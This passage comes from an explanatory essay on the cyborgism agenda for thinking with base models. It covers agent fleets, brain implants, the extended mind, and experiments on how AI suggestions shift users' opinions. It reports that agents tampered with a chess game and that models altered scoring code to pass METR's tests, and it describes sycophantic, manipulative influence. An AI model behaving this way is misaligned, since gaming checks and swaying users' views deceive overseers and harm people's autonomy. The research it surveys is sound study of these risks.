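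Cyborgism's later tools moved some way towards agents. In Pantheon, a chat model chooses what the user sees, and an agent wrote much of the code for coloom, a recent successor to Loom. But neither tool pursues a research goal of its own. Companies that had never adopted cyborgism made the much larger move towards agents, and there is no sign that they needed records of skilled Loom users to do it.

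As for the third failure, there is little evidence that capabilities researchers gained much from cyborgism's tools. They mostly adopted coding assistants and agents. Kees and janus had considered secrecy as a safeguard, and the better versions of Loom were private in 2023. Secrecy also makes the agenda harder to judge, because outsiders can't tell an unsuccessful project from a successful one that publishes little.

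Kees and janus knew that their restraint might not be enough. They mention the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when many groups can each take a step that would affect everyone. Suppose 20 groups consider a harmful project, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of misjudging it as beneficial. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Keeping the best Loom private didn't stop other programmers from building their own.

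### Research led by agents

AI companies want to hand much of their own research to agents. In October 2025 OpenAI said it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Anthropic has said that Claude already writes most of the company's new code.

Neither statement shows whether agents help alignment research more than capabilities research, which was the comparison Kees and janus cared about. Writing code is also only part of research, because someone still has to decide which questions are worth asking and whether the answers are right.

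One cyborgist argument for keeping people involved throughout is that they can reject a bad decision before later work depends on it. This means many more interruptions, which are worthwhile only if the person can recognise the bad decision at the time.

Alignment researchers also use models for much simpler work. The 2025 review drew on more than 3,000 links, which language models filtered and sorted one simple task at a time while people checked the results. AI wasn't very good at reorganising the review's categories, so people did most of the classification. Errors still got through. After publication, a reader from the company AE Studio reported that the titles of three of its listed outputs appeared to be invented, and that a supposed critique linked to a placeholder address.

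This is nearly the reverse of what Kees and janus had in mind. The models did the chores that the two thought a base model was poorly suited to, and people did the open-ended thinking without the models. That division was probably sensible for a review that has to be accurate. It also suggests why researchers might adopt ordinary assistants before a tool like Loom, since they can hand over a tedious task without changing how they think.

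### One person and many agents

*Building AI Research Fleets*, a LessWrong post from January 2025, discusses research in which people organise many AI systems at once. It links to "Cyborgism", but managing a fleet of agents differs from steering a base model.

Suppose each agent works for an hour before it needs a decision, and each decision takes the person five minutes. One person can then keep up to 13 agents busy, because while one waits for a decision the other 12 can be working. Each agent gets the person's attention for about 8 per cent of the time. If agents can work for eight hours between decisions, the same person can manage up to 97, and each gets about 1 per cent. In general, the largest number of agents is

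1 + t/r,

where t is the time an agent works alone and r is the time the person needs for each decision.

Better agents therefore loosen the connection between person and model, even if the person works just as hard. Someone managing agents may choose the questions, approve the plans and reject the results, but the agents make all the smaller decisions in between. In the terms of "Cyborgism", these agents are genies, and the person is no longer the only one directing the research.

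Long gaps between decisions also make each decision harder. Five minutes may be enough to approve a paragraph, but not to find a mistake in eight hours of experiments. If a proper check takes an hour, one person can supervise only nine agents instead of 97. To keep all 97 busy, they would have to approve work without understanding it.

A researcher could still combine the two ways of working by using a base model to explore what question to ask, since unexpected ideas are most useful there, and then giving the experiments to agents. This would keep close coupling for the part of the work that people find hardest to specify in advance, but it would abandon the original rule against agents.

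### Overtaken or right about the danger

Agents may have made cyborgism obsolete. Kees and janus designed it around models that couldn't pursue goals, stay on topic or work reliably, and developers have since greatly reduced all three problems. Companies now use autonomous assistants every day, while cyborgism has no comparable results.

The other reading is that the warning about agents is proving right. In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, told AI agents to beat a strong chess program. It reported in *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* that some of them tampered with the game instead of trying to win fairly. METR reported the same year that some of the most advanced models had cheated on its tests, for example by altering the code that scored their work.

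Cheating on a test is much less serious than the loss of control over civilisation that Kees and janus predicted, but it shows that agents can pursue a goal in ways nobody intended. A person who approves every few sentences has more chances to notice when this happens. Keeping a person involved also slows a system down, and one reader of "Cyborgism" pointed out in 2023 that this limits the damage as well as the benefit.

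But a slow, safe system protects people only if it replaces the fast one. When the LessWrong editors featured "Cyborgism", one of them praised it as a "less doomed" strategy because it left the hard part of alignment to people instead of hoping an AI would solve it. The companies building agents had no reason to do the same. Researchers who share this worry now have more to do on AI control, which tries to limit the harm from agents that companies already use.

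## Whether software gives what implants promise

Cyborgism doesn't use a brain implant, the device most people associate with the word "cyborg". Whether its users lose anything by going without one depends on what an implant would do for them. Two prominent backers of brain implants have explained their hopes for the devices at some length.

Elon Musk founded Neuralink in 2016 and explained why a year later in interviews for Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future* (2017). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, set out his view in an essay, *The Merge* (2017). Altman also co-founded Merge Labs, which aims to link brains to computers without placing electrodes in brain tissue. Merge Labs has raised $252 million, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* (2026). Between them, the two men and their companies promise five things.

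1. People and machines would exchange information much faster. Musk compares today's output to a "tiny straw".
2. Machines would receive thoughts that people haven't put into words. Musk imagines "uncompressed direct conceptual communication".
3. Using AI would feel seamless. Musk expects an added layer of the mind that "feels like it's part of you", and OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) gives the aim as letting anyone "seamlessly interact with AI".
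4. People would keep pace with AI. Musk fears that an AI would otherwise "go by itself", because people are too slow to talk to.
5. People and AI would share the same interests. Altman expects two species that both want to be dominant to come into conflict, and would prefer "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else".

Altman also claims that the merge "has already started", because phones tell people what to do and social media feeds determine how they feel. On his account an implant is optional, since the merge could take many forms, including electrodes in the brain or a close friendship with a chatbot. Hudson (2017), in *We're not in the merge*, replied that Altman seemed to mean the point at which human intelligence starts to accelerate, and that this hadn't happened. Altman's example of social media feeds also concerns people's moods rather than any improvement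 in their thinking.

### Faster exchange

People already exchange words with computers fairly quickly. *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal et al., 2018) found that 168,000 volunteers typed an average of 52 words a minute. In conversation, people speak at about 160 words a minute. *How Many Words Do We Read per Minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies and found an average of 238 words a minute for silent reading of non-fiction.

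The fastest implants for language decode attempted speech in people who can no longer speak clearly. *A High-Performance Speech Neuroprosthesis* (Willett et al., 2023) describes a system that reached 62 words a minute with one patient but got about 24 per cent of the words wrong. *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (Card et al., 2024) describes one that got under 3 per cent wrong with another patient, who conversed at about 32 words a minute.

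| Channel | Words per minute | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Silent reading | 238 | – |
| Conversation | about 160 | – |
| Typing | 52 | – |
| Speech implant (Willett and colleagues) | 62 | 24% |
| Speech implant (Card and colleagues) | about 32 | under 3% |

These results are remarkable for people who have lost their speech, but healthy people would gain nothing from them because they can already dictate to a computer several times faster.

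Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, uses his implant to move a cursor. The company measures his speed in bits per second, using a game in which the player clicks on one square in a large grid. If the grid has a thousand squares, each correct click carries about ten bits. In 2024 Neuralink reported that Arbaugh's best speed was 8 bits per second, or roughly one correct click every 1.2 seconds, and that its own engineers reached about 10 with a mouse.

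Musk expects far more. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk* (2024), he guesses that implants might reach a megabit per second within five years. He also argues that people communicate at less than one bit per second over a whole day, because a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody sends that many tokens in a day. This counts each token as one bit, which is too low, but averaging over the whole day is the larger problem. Someone who speaks 16,000 words a day at 160 words a minute talks for 100 minutes. They don't use the channel for the other 22 hours, so a faster one would hardly change the average.

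It isn't clear what a person would send at a megabit per second. Wait But Why reproduces a chart by the neuroscientist Moran Cerf that puts human thinking at 30 bits per second. If an average word carries ten bits, ordinary speech already runs at about 27 bits per second. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that people think and act at about 10 bits per second, and suggests that Elon Musk could use a telephone instead of an implant. Both estimates of the speed of thought depend heavily on what counts as thinking. A mental image of a face may hold much more information than anyone could report in a second.

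Sending choices to the computer faster would hardly help a Loom user. Suppose they read five continuations of 45 words each and pick one. Reading takes about 56 seconds at 240 words a minute, and the choice carries at most 2.3 bits. An implant as fast as Arbaugh's could send that choice in 0.3 seconds. A mouse click might take a second, so the implant would save less than a second in each minute.

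Amdahl's law limits how much time faster exchange could save. Suppose thinking and judging take 42 minutes of a one-hour session, and typing, waiting and reading take the other 18. A channel that moved everything instantly would cut the session to 42 minutes, making it 1.43 times as fast. If typing takes 6 of those 18 minutes and the implant speeds up only typing, the session could be at most 1.11 times as fast. Reading may be harder to remove, because people do much of their judging while they read.

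### Thoughts without words

Advocates of implants can reply that this arithmetic treats the 42 minutes as fixed, whereas a direct link could change thinking itself. Musk describes language as lossy compression, in which a speaker reduces a thought to a few words and the listener has to guess the rest. His example is a bouquet of flowers, which a person can picture clearly but would need many words to describe even roughly. The novelist Ramez Naam suggested to Wait But Why that someone might imagine an object while a computer filled in the physical constraints, correcting the picture as they thought. In its launch statement, reposted on Live Forever Club's *Merge Labs* page, Merge Labs similarly hopes to "expand what we can imagine and create alongside advanced AI".

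Nobody has shown that an implant helps a healthy person think better. The published trials mostly restore abilities that patients have lost, usually by decoding signals for a movement or word the person is already trying to produce. Kunz and colleagues (2025), in *Inner Speech in Motor Cortex and Implications for Speech Neuroprostheses*, went a little further and decoded sentences that people with paralysis only imagined saying. At best, the system got about three in four words right from a large vocabulary. The participants had already put these thoughts into words, so the system did not access thought before words.

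In the same experiments, Kunz and colleagues could sometimes detect numbers that participants were counting silently, even though the participants hadn't been told to imagine speaking. Musk had assured Wait But Why that nobody could read a user's thoughts unless the user willed it. The researchers also tested a privacy safeguard in which participants imagined a password to switch the decoder on.

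Recordings made from outside the skull have come closest to reading the meaning of a thought. Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Reconstruction of Continuous Language from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, had three people each listen to 16 hours of stories in an MRI scanner. A language model then proposed continuations of a text, and a second program kept the ones that best predicted the person's brain activity. The method resembles Loom, except that brain activity determines which continuations are kept. It recovered the gist of stories that people heard or imagined, and of silent films they watched, though usually not the exact words. It can't yet compete with a keyboard, because an MRI scanner fills a room and measures slow changes in blood oxygen.

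It is also uncertain how much of a thought exists before it is put into words. Musk himself said in 2024 that compressing an idea may force people to find "what is most essential" in it, and that people with faster connections would probably become more verbose. He compared this to software growing bloated as computers gained memory. If writing helps to form an idea, a machine that received the idea before it was written would get a less finished version.

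Software offers another way to help someone who can't express a thought. A language model can suggest several wordings, and the person may recognise one as what they meant. They may be mistaken, though, because a fluent sentence can replace a vague idea instead of expressing it. *Homo Cyberneticus* (Rekimoto, 2019) describes something between a keyboard and an implant, a system that turns ultrasound images of the mouth into speech while the user silently moves their lips and tongue. Users hear the result and adjust their movements, so the person and the neural network both learn. Rekimoto sees invasive links as a possible later extension of this work.

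The best evidence that technology can change how people think involves no brain device. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. After programs overtook the best humans in 2016, the players' decisions became better and more original. The study compares periods, so other changes in the game may have contributed. The players also learned from the programs between games and then played alone, which is a looser connection than either Musk or proponents of cyborgism have in mind.

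### Seamless use and the extended mind

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that a tool outside the body can be part of a person's mind. They begin with Tetris, a video game in which players fit falling shapes together. Turning a shape in their head takes a player about a second, while choosing and pressing a button to turn it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds. They then imagine a player whose brain implant turns the shape as fast as the computer does. If turning the shape with the implant counts as thinking, they see no good reason to deny that turning it with the button does too, because being inside or outside the skull makes no difference in itself.

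Clark and Chalmers extend the argument to beliefs with the story of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address, while another visitor, Inga, remembers it. They hold that Otto already believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, just as Inga did before she recalled it, because his notebook plays the same role as her memory. They point to four features of the notebook that make this plausible, and a language model that stores information about its user shares only some of them.

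| Condition | Otto's notebook | A language model with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Constant presence | He rarely does anything without it | Close to met for someone with a phone, except when the service is down |
| Easy access | He can find the address at once | Mostly met, but the same question may get different answers |
| Automatic endorsement | He believes what he reads there | Possible, but unwise when the answer may be wrong |
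| Past endorsement | He wrote the address down because he believed it | Met for facts the user supplied, but not for new answers |

Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether a person must have endorsed a belief in the past, since people can acquire beliefs without noticing. If past endorsement isn't required, a new answer from a model might still count as the user's belief. The requirement of automatic endorsement is harder to drop, because a user who doesn't accept the answer automatically is consulting a source instead of remembering.

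If 2 per cent of a model's answers are wrong, someone who consults it 50 times a day and believes every answer will pick up one false belief a day on average. They could check every answer, but then the model would no longer work like Otto's notebook. People also trust their own memories, which make mistakes, but nobody else profits from the mistakes in Inga's memory. A company owns the model, can change it overnight and may want its users to believe or buy particular things. The philosopher Kim Sterelny made a similar point in 2004 about tools for thinking in general. Other people can tamper with information kept in a shared space, so a sensible person stays on guard when using it.

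Loom fails the test of automatic endorsement by design. A user who rejects nine continuations in ten doesn't automatically believe what the model writes. By the standard of Otto's notebook, the model is therefore not part of what a cyborg believes, even though *Cyborgism* aims for the human and model to think as one mind. The Tetris example fits Loom better because the tool there takes part in a process, and a player doesn't have to endorse every position of the shape on the way to the right one.

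Clark (2025) has since applied his view to chatbots in *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, arguing that it is basic human nature to build "hybrid thinking systems" out of biological and other parts. He cites the Go results as an example of AI widening human thought, and he wants people to learn which of their new tools to trust and when. This advice is sensible, but it replaces automatic trust with a learned skill that people have to update for every new version of the model.

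Some critics reject the whole approach. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa have argued since 2001 that a close connection with a tool doesn't make the tool part of a mind, however useful it is. Others accept that minds can extend but doubt that generative AI extends them in the usual sense. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) place creating with generative AI between creation that a person directs from within and creation that outside processes help to carry out. Otto's notebook returns what he wrote, while a model can supply part of what a writer goes on to intend. They think this is closer to dealing with another person than to using a notebook, though not the same as either. They also place such work between the exchange of whole remarks in a conversation and the tiny steps of neural activity, and choosing text every few sentences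 fits that description fairly well.

Musk hopes an implant would remove the remaining gap. When the AI solved a problem, the user would think "Aha! I got it" rather than "My AI got it". Tim Urban, who writes Wait But Why, admitted he could hold on to this idea only for moments before the AI seemed separate again. In conversation, he and Naam imagined several levels of access to knowledge. At the lowest, the answer to a question appears as text in the mind's eye. Two levels up, the person knows the answer and can't tell whether it came from their own memory or the cloud.

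Such a person would fully meet the condition of automatic endorsement and could not single out the machine's contributions to check them. Urban worried that a hacker could change someone's vote this way without their noticing. Text on a screen interrupts thought, but the interruption shows the reader where the idea came from. A user who wants to stay in charge of the thinking needs some of that interruption, so a fully seamless connection may be worse than the one software offers now.

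### Keeping pace

Musk's case for keeping pace with AI assumes that slow communication is what holds people back. He told Lex Fridman that if an AI can communicate at terabits per second and a person at bits per second, the AI might as well be talking to a tree. But a faster connection doesn't make the person's brain run faster. If someone thinks at 30 bits per second, they would need more than nine hours to consider what a megabit-per-second connection sends in one second. If they let the AI act on most of it without them, they wouldn't be keeping pace.

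Urban raised the gap in thinking speed with Musk. Musk conceded that more bandwidth wouldn't solve every problem, but called it "directionally correct". This modest claim may well be true, but it applies equally to a better screen.

Software has the same limit, because the person still has to read and judge what the model writes. But people can use a new model as soon as they have access to it, while an implant must first pass trials. Musk said in 2017 that the pace of progress on implants mattered because superintelligence shouldn't arrive too long before a merged brain-computer interface. He expected people without disabilities to be using implants in eight to ten years, or between 2025 and 2027. As of January 2026, most implants were still medical. MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don't Believe It* (2017) reports that Facebook made a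 bolder forecast the same month, promising a cap within two years that would transmit 100 words a minute from the brain. Facebook gave up on the headset in 2021.

By 2024 Musk had also suggested that people might remain useful as a "source of will". He described the brain as a limbic system that supplies simple desires and a much cleverer cortex that works to satisfy them. AI would form a third layer that served the other two. If this worked, people wouldn't need to keep pace with AI, because they would supply the desires and it would do the planning. In the terms of *Cyborgism*, they would be using AI more as a genie than as something they steer.

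### Sharing interests

Musk's argument about shared interests also rests on the three-layer picture. He told Wait But Why that the more separate an AI is, the more likely it is to turn on people, and that with "tight symbiosis" it would no longer be separate from its user. But the cortex serves the limbic system because the two evolved together in one body and die if it dies, not because the connection between them is fast. An AI in a data centre has no such stake in its user's survival, and a faster connection wouldn't give it one.

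Altman's own examples weaken his argument here. He believed the merge had begun because feeds and search engines were already shaping people's thoughts, and he described becoming "extremely addicted to the internet". Those systems were closely connected to him but served their makers' aims, so the connection did not create the shared interests he hoped a merge would bring.

Musk's second argument is that if billions of people each had an AI extension, no single person or company could easily dominate the rest. Axios' *Elon Musk* quotes him calling this "a sort of democratization of intelligence". Wide ownership might well limit the damage one person could do, but that depends on who controls the AI and how many people can afford it. If a few companies ran the models behind a billion implants or chat windows, those companies would still hold the power.

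Cyborgism tries to avoid coupling people to a model with interests of its own by using a base model, which is supposed to have none. Whether that works depends on the model's training and the person's judgement, both with software and with implants.

### What software already has

Software requires no surgery. To give Arbaugh his implant, a surgeon cut a circle out of his skull so that a robot could sew fine threads into the part of his brain that controls movement, as Vance describes in *The Merge*, an article in LIFE magazine. Electrodes get a clearer signal the closer they are to neurons, but according to Core Memory, placing them deeper raises the risk of damage, and scarring can weaken the signal over time. Musk said that only 10 to 15 per cent of the electrodes were working when Arbaugh reached his record speeds.

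Replacing a program is also easy. Vance notes that Arbaugh, as the first patient, had by definition received the worst implant Neuralink would ever make. A Loom user, by contrast, can switch to a better model in the middle of a document. Yager designed his exocortex around this advantage. He keeps the agents separate from the system that carries their messages, so a user can add an agent by writing a small piece of connecting software.

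A person can also stop using the software, for an hour or a year, without surgery. Stopping may still be hard. Musk compares being without a phone to missing a limb.

Merge Labs hopes to remove the first of these differences. It plans to read the brain with ultrasound, which can reach several centimetres into tissue, while today's implants reach a few millimetres. Proteins attached to the neurons would strengthen the signal. An early device might sit under the skull, on the membrane around the brain, and a later one might stay outside the head. But gene therapy would presumably have to deliver the proteins, and no existing therapy spreads widely enough through the brain. A user could take off an external device but might not be able to remove the proteins. Alex Blania, another founder, expects the work to take many years.

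Software is a weaker substitute for an implant when the user has severe paralysis. Before his operation, Arbaugh tapped a screen with a stick held in his mouth. The implant gave him a much better way to use a computer, which Loom alone could not have done. Someone in his position might reasonably want both the implant and Loom.

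## How the model influences the person

Cyborgism's safety argument depends on the person being "the only one steering". Readers doubted this premise as soon as *Cyborgism* appeared, and experiments on writing with AI have since strengthened that doubt.

### The dispute over who steers

David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, raised what he considered the most fundamental objection to becoming a cyborg: "we don't know how to say whether a person retains control" of the cyborg they join. One of the proposal's defenders agreed that this was important, but asked whether it was any more worrying for cyborgs than for other systems that keep a person involved. The defender didn't answer Krueger's question, but thought the whole point was to work out how to build systems in which the person stays fully in control.

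In their post, Kees and janus had already acknowledged a significant risk that people will build systems in which the human isn't the source of agency, because nobody has made the relevant intuitions precise. Until someone does, avoiding such systems depends on the researchers' good judgement, which is a weak safeguard if the model can influence it.

Krueger described three possible outcomes for someone who became a cyborg without understanding what they were doing: the person would be in control, the machine would be, or the result would be something in between. Only the first seemed safe enough to Krueger. Someone replied that a more likely failure was that the person and machine together would have goals neither had before. The same person thought aligning cyborgs would still be easier in many ways than aligning AI, because the problem develops gradually and technology has always influenced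 how people think.

A reader called metasemi liked the proposal but argued that its central claim was false if stated without conditions, because the model also steers the text within its own contributions. By the time a person reads a continuation of several sentences, the model has already set the subject, tone and line of argument. metasemi also asked what to make of simulated characters that seem to pursue goals, and wanted researchers to test the claim thoroughly instead of treating it as a hunch.

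janus's own testimony supports metasemi. By selecting continuations, janus felt able to take the text anywhere without writing a word. But they seemed to get far more out of the model than they put in, and they found the nature of their control "mysterious". They hadn't chosen the story in which the manual for Loom appeared, or even that it would be a manual. The ideas in these stories filled their mind when they were away from the computer, and they went on to build the tool. janus says the manual put into words what was already in their mind. That may be true, but someone who had picked up the idea from the text might say the same.

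The condition that only the person steers was meant to keep the text from ending up somewhere the person wouldn't have taken it. Kees and janus could reply that a base model has no preferences, so nothing it does to the text is steering. The condition may well be met under that definition, but the text can still end up somewhere the person wouldn't have taken it.

### A free choice among biased options

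Suppose a researcher uses a base model to write an exploratory essay on whether people will be able to supervise advanced AI. Eighty per cent of the model's continuations are optimistic and 20 per cent are pessimistic. The researcher has no firm view and always keeps the best-written continuation. If the optimistic and pessimistic continuations are equally well written, about 16 of 20 kept passages will be optimistic. The essay follows the model's bias even though the researcher chose each passage freely and may have rejected four continuations for each one they kept.

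A researcher with a preference can push back. Suppose they read continuations one at a time and are w times as likely to keep a pessimistic one as an optimistic one. If a share s of the model's continuations is pessimistic, the odds that a kept passage is pessimistic are

w · s / (1 − s).

If 20% of the passages a model generates are pessimistic (s = 0.2), a researcher who favours pessimistic passages two to one will produce an essay that is one-third pessimistic. A researcher who favours them four to one will produce an evenly balanced essay, which might look like the work of someone with no preference. On a logarithmic scale, the person's preference and the model's bias add, so both determine the essay's direction, even though only the person has a preference.

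A person's strong preferences don't help when the model rarely generates the view they prefer. If only 5 per cent of continuations express it, a batch of five includes it only 23 per cent of the time. The person can type the missing view, but only if they think of it.

Base models get some of these biases from their training text. Kees and janus said that alignment researchers needn't worry about embarrassing output the way a company does. One reader of *Cyborgism* replied that if a model writes, without playing a role, that men are doctors and women are nurses, this reveals a mistake in its picture of the world, which matters to anyone who wants to think with it.

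### Sameness across users

If many people use the same model, its biases can affect a whole field. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, ran an online experiment in which some people wrote short stories with ideas from a language model and others wrote without them. Readers judged the stories written with AI ideas to be more creative, better written and more enjoyable, especially when they came from less creative writers. But these stories were also more alike. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer gains from using the model while the range of stories shrinks. *Human vs. LLM Creativity* describes other research with similar findings, in which AI help produced more ideas but didn't increase their collective diversity, and may have reduced it.

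Loom users with similar tastes may still produce similar work, even though cyborgism relies on variety. Suppose one idea appears in 10 per cent of a model's continuations, and every researcher in a field would consider it the best. If each researcher reads one continuation, about 10 per cent of them get that idea. If each reads twenty, 88 per cent see it and choose it. Larger batches make people's work more varied only if their tastes differ. Alignment research is a small field whose members read much of the same work, so their tastes may overlap a good deal.

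### When the model's words become the person's

A suggestion can also change what people think by changing what they write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The others had an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly instructed it to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Participants could accept a suggestion word by word, ignore it or ask for another.

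People with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for its side in their sentences, even though on average they accepted only 11.5 per cent of their sentences whole from it. They wrote 63 per cent entirely by themselves and another 25 per cent jointly with the assistant. Haste explains part of the effect. On a scale from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good), the assistant moved the average opinion in a post by 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds, and still moved it by 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes.

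In a survey after the task, 45 per cent of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of the control group. That is a shift of 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical assistant produced a shift of 0.19 in the other direction. The effects were small, but they came from about six minutes of writing. Jakesch and colleagues measured them in the same session, so the results don't show how long the changes lasted. The researchers also deliberately made the assistants strongly one-sided to find out what such a tool could do.

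Few participants noticed that the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced. Thirty per cent said so when the assistant disagreed with them, and only 10 per cent when it agreed. Most also believed that it hadn't affected their argument. One reader of *Cyborgism* had written that they felt most completely themselves when their thoughts were intertwined with an AI's. That may describe the experience accurately, but people in this experiment also felt that their arguments were their own.

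Jakesch and colleagues doubt that new information explains the whole effect. If the assistant had gradually convinced people, their writing should have moved towards the view it suggested, but the difference was already there in the first sentence. Another possible explanation is self-perception theory, which holds that people partly infer their opinions from their own behaviour. Someone who has just written that social media brings people together may conclude that they believe it.

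Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues tested similar assistants on more divisive topics in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty, standardised tests and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, reports that participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position.

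Warnings didn't stop biased AI suggestions from shifting people's opinions. "We told people before, and after, to be careful," Naaman told Scientific American, and "nothing helped". Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions also changed opinions more than ready-written arguments did. This fits the idea that taking part in the writing influences people, though they may also scrutinize an argument less when it arrives in small pieces.

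A Loom user is exposed to much more model text than these participants were, since the model may write nearly everything. But the participants were stating their own opinions, whereas Loom users often generate fiction or the comments of an imaginary critic. If the model influences people because they take its words as their own, attributing the words to an invented speaker may give some protection. That protection probably weakens when a researcher copies the critic's paragraph into a paper.

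### Agreement and confidence

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter people or agree with them too readily. Developers usually blame it on post-training. Raters like answers that agree with them, so training on their ratings rewards agreement. Base models haven't had this training, but they can still agree too much, because a text that begins by arguing for something usually goes on arguing for it.

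Jakesch and colleagues ran into a version of this problem with an assistant that used text-davinci-002, the tuned model that janus had studied for mode collapse. A hidden instruction at the start of the text assigned the assistant a side, but when participants argued strongly for the other side, the model continued their argument despite the instruction. The researchers had to repeat the instruction just before the participant's latest sentence to keep the assistant on its assigned side. Someone who gives a model the first half of an argument should therefore expect a second half that supports it, whether or not the argument is good.

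This is harmless if the person recognises it as continuation, but not if they take it as a second opinion. Suppose a researcher thinks an idea has a 60 per cent chance of being right. A competent colleague endorses 80 per cent of right ideas and 30 per cent of wrong ones, so the colleague's approval should raise the researcher's confidence to

0.6 × 0.8 / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.8.

If a model endorses 90 per cent of right ideas and 90 per cent of wrong ones, its approval gives no information, so a researcher who is 60 per cent confident in an idea should stay at 60 per cent. A researcher who trusts the model as much as a colleague whose approval would justify 80 per cent confidence will wrongly go up to 80 per cent. If they treat five approving continuations as approval from five such colleagues judging independently, they will wrongly end up over 99 per cent confident.

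Agreement can also stop people from checking their work. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2025) showed people groups of 12 faces and asked whether each group looked more sad or more happy. After answering, participants saw a biased algorithm's answer and could change their own. They changed it 32.7 per cent of the time when the algorithm disagreed and 0.3 per cent of the time when it agreed. Participants were therefore almost certain to keep an answer that both they and the algorithm had got wrong, although few people would reconsider an easy question after being told they were right.

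The algorithm also made people's own judgements more biased. At first they had leaned slightly towards "sad", but this lean disappeared with practice before they saw any of the algorithm's answers. The feedback loop in the title forms when an algorithm learns a slight bias from people's answers, exaggerates it and passes it back to them. The algorithm judged faces and wasn't a language model, so we can learn little about Loom from its numbers. But Kees and janus's third stage, in which developers train personalised models on records of people's sessions, would create the same kind of loop, because the records would contain choices that an earlier model had already influenced.

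Studies of chat assistants suggest that people like being agreed with and often mistake it for fairness. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 paper in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, who found that leading AI models often give sycophantic answers. These answers made people less willing to take responsibility or repair a personal conflict, and made them trust and depend on the model more. The Transmitter reports that participants often called sycophantic models "objective", "fair" or "honest", even when the models only repeated the participants' views.

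A Loom user can produce the same effect with a model that has no tendency to flatter, solely through their choice of which outputs to keep. Suppose half of the comments a base model writes on a draft are favourable, and the draft's author is three times as likely to keep a favourable comment as a critical one. Three-quarters of the remaining comments will be favourable, and the author may come to think the draft has been well received.

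### Patterns in real conversations

These experiments put people in artificial situations for short periods. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked instead at 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. Their definition of disempowerment bears on Krueger's question. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person has inaccurate beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that don't reflect their own values, or acts against those values. Losing a skill or deferring to someone else doesn't count in itself.

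The definition helps explain what losing control would mean, but it is hard to apply because a transcript rarely shows a person's values. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Claude models rated the transcripts on a four-level scale, and over 95 per cent of their ratings were within one level of a human's.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant might badly distort someone's picture of reality, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Signs that someone had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048 per cent. In another 0.018 per cent, the person appeared to have acted against their own values. Some sent a message the assistant had drafted and later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". The true figures could be higher, because people may not notice the influence or may not return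 to the same conversation to mention it.

About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1 per cent of those on software development. Alignment research is hard to place in this range because it is technical but also involves value questions and arguments that are hard to check.

The assistant mostly confirmed, with enthusiasm, false beliefs that people already suspected were true, and seldom invented new ones. People built on the confirmation and returned for more of it. In the most severe cases, these beliefs included delusions. In other conversations, people asked whether they or their partners were in the wrong and accepted the assistant's answer with little resistance.

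People also tended to approve of these conversations. In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which people seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average only when there were signs that someone had acted or judged against their own values, and those signs often included regret. This is a concern for Loom, where the person's immediate reaction decides which continuation is kept. Sharma and colleagues caution that people rated whole conversations, and that it is unknown how they would have rated different replies.

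Researchers also tried selecting among Claude's answers automatically, using a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. On 360 prompts written to invite disempowering replies, choosing the top-rated of up to 32 answers neither reduced the share of disempowering replies nor increased it much. Selection removes an undesirable quality only if the person or model doing the selecting disfavors it.

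Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with human–AI teams before they compete with fully autonomous AI. If those teams are more productive but their work no longer reflects their human members' values, important work could drift away from human values while people still appear to be in charge. A cyborg is a human–AI team, so keeping a person involved isn't enough to prevent this.

### Deliberate persuasion

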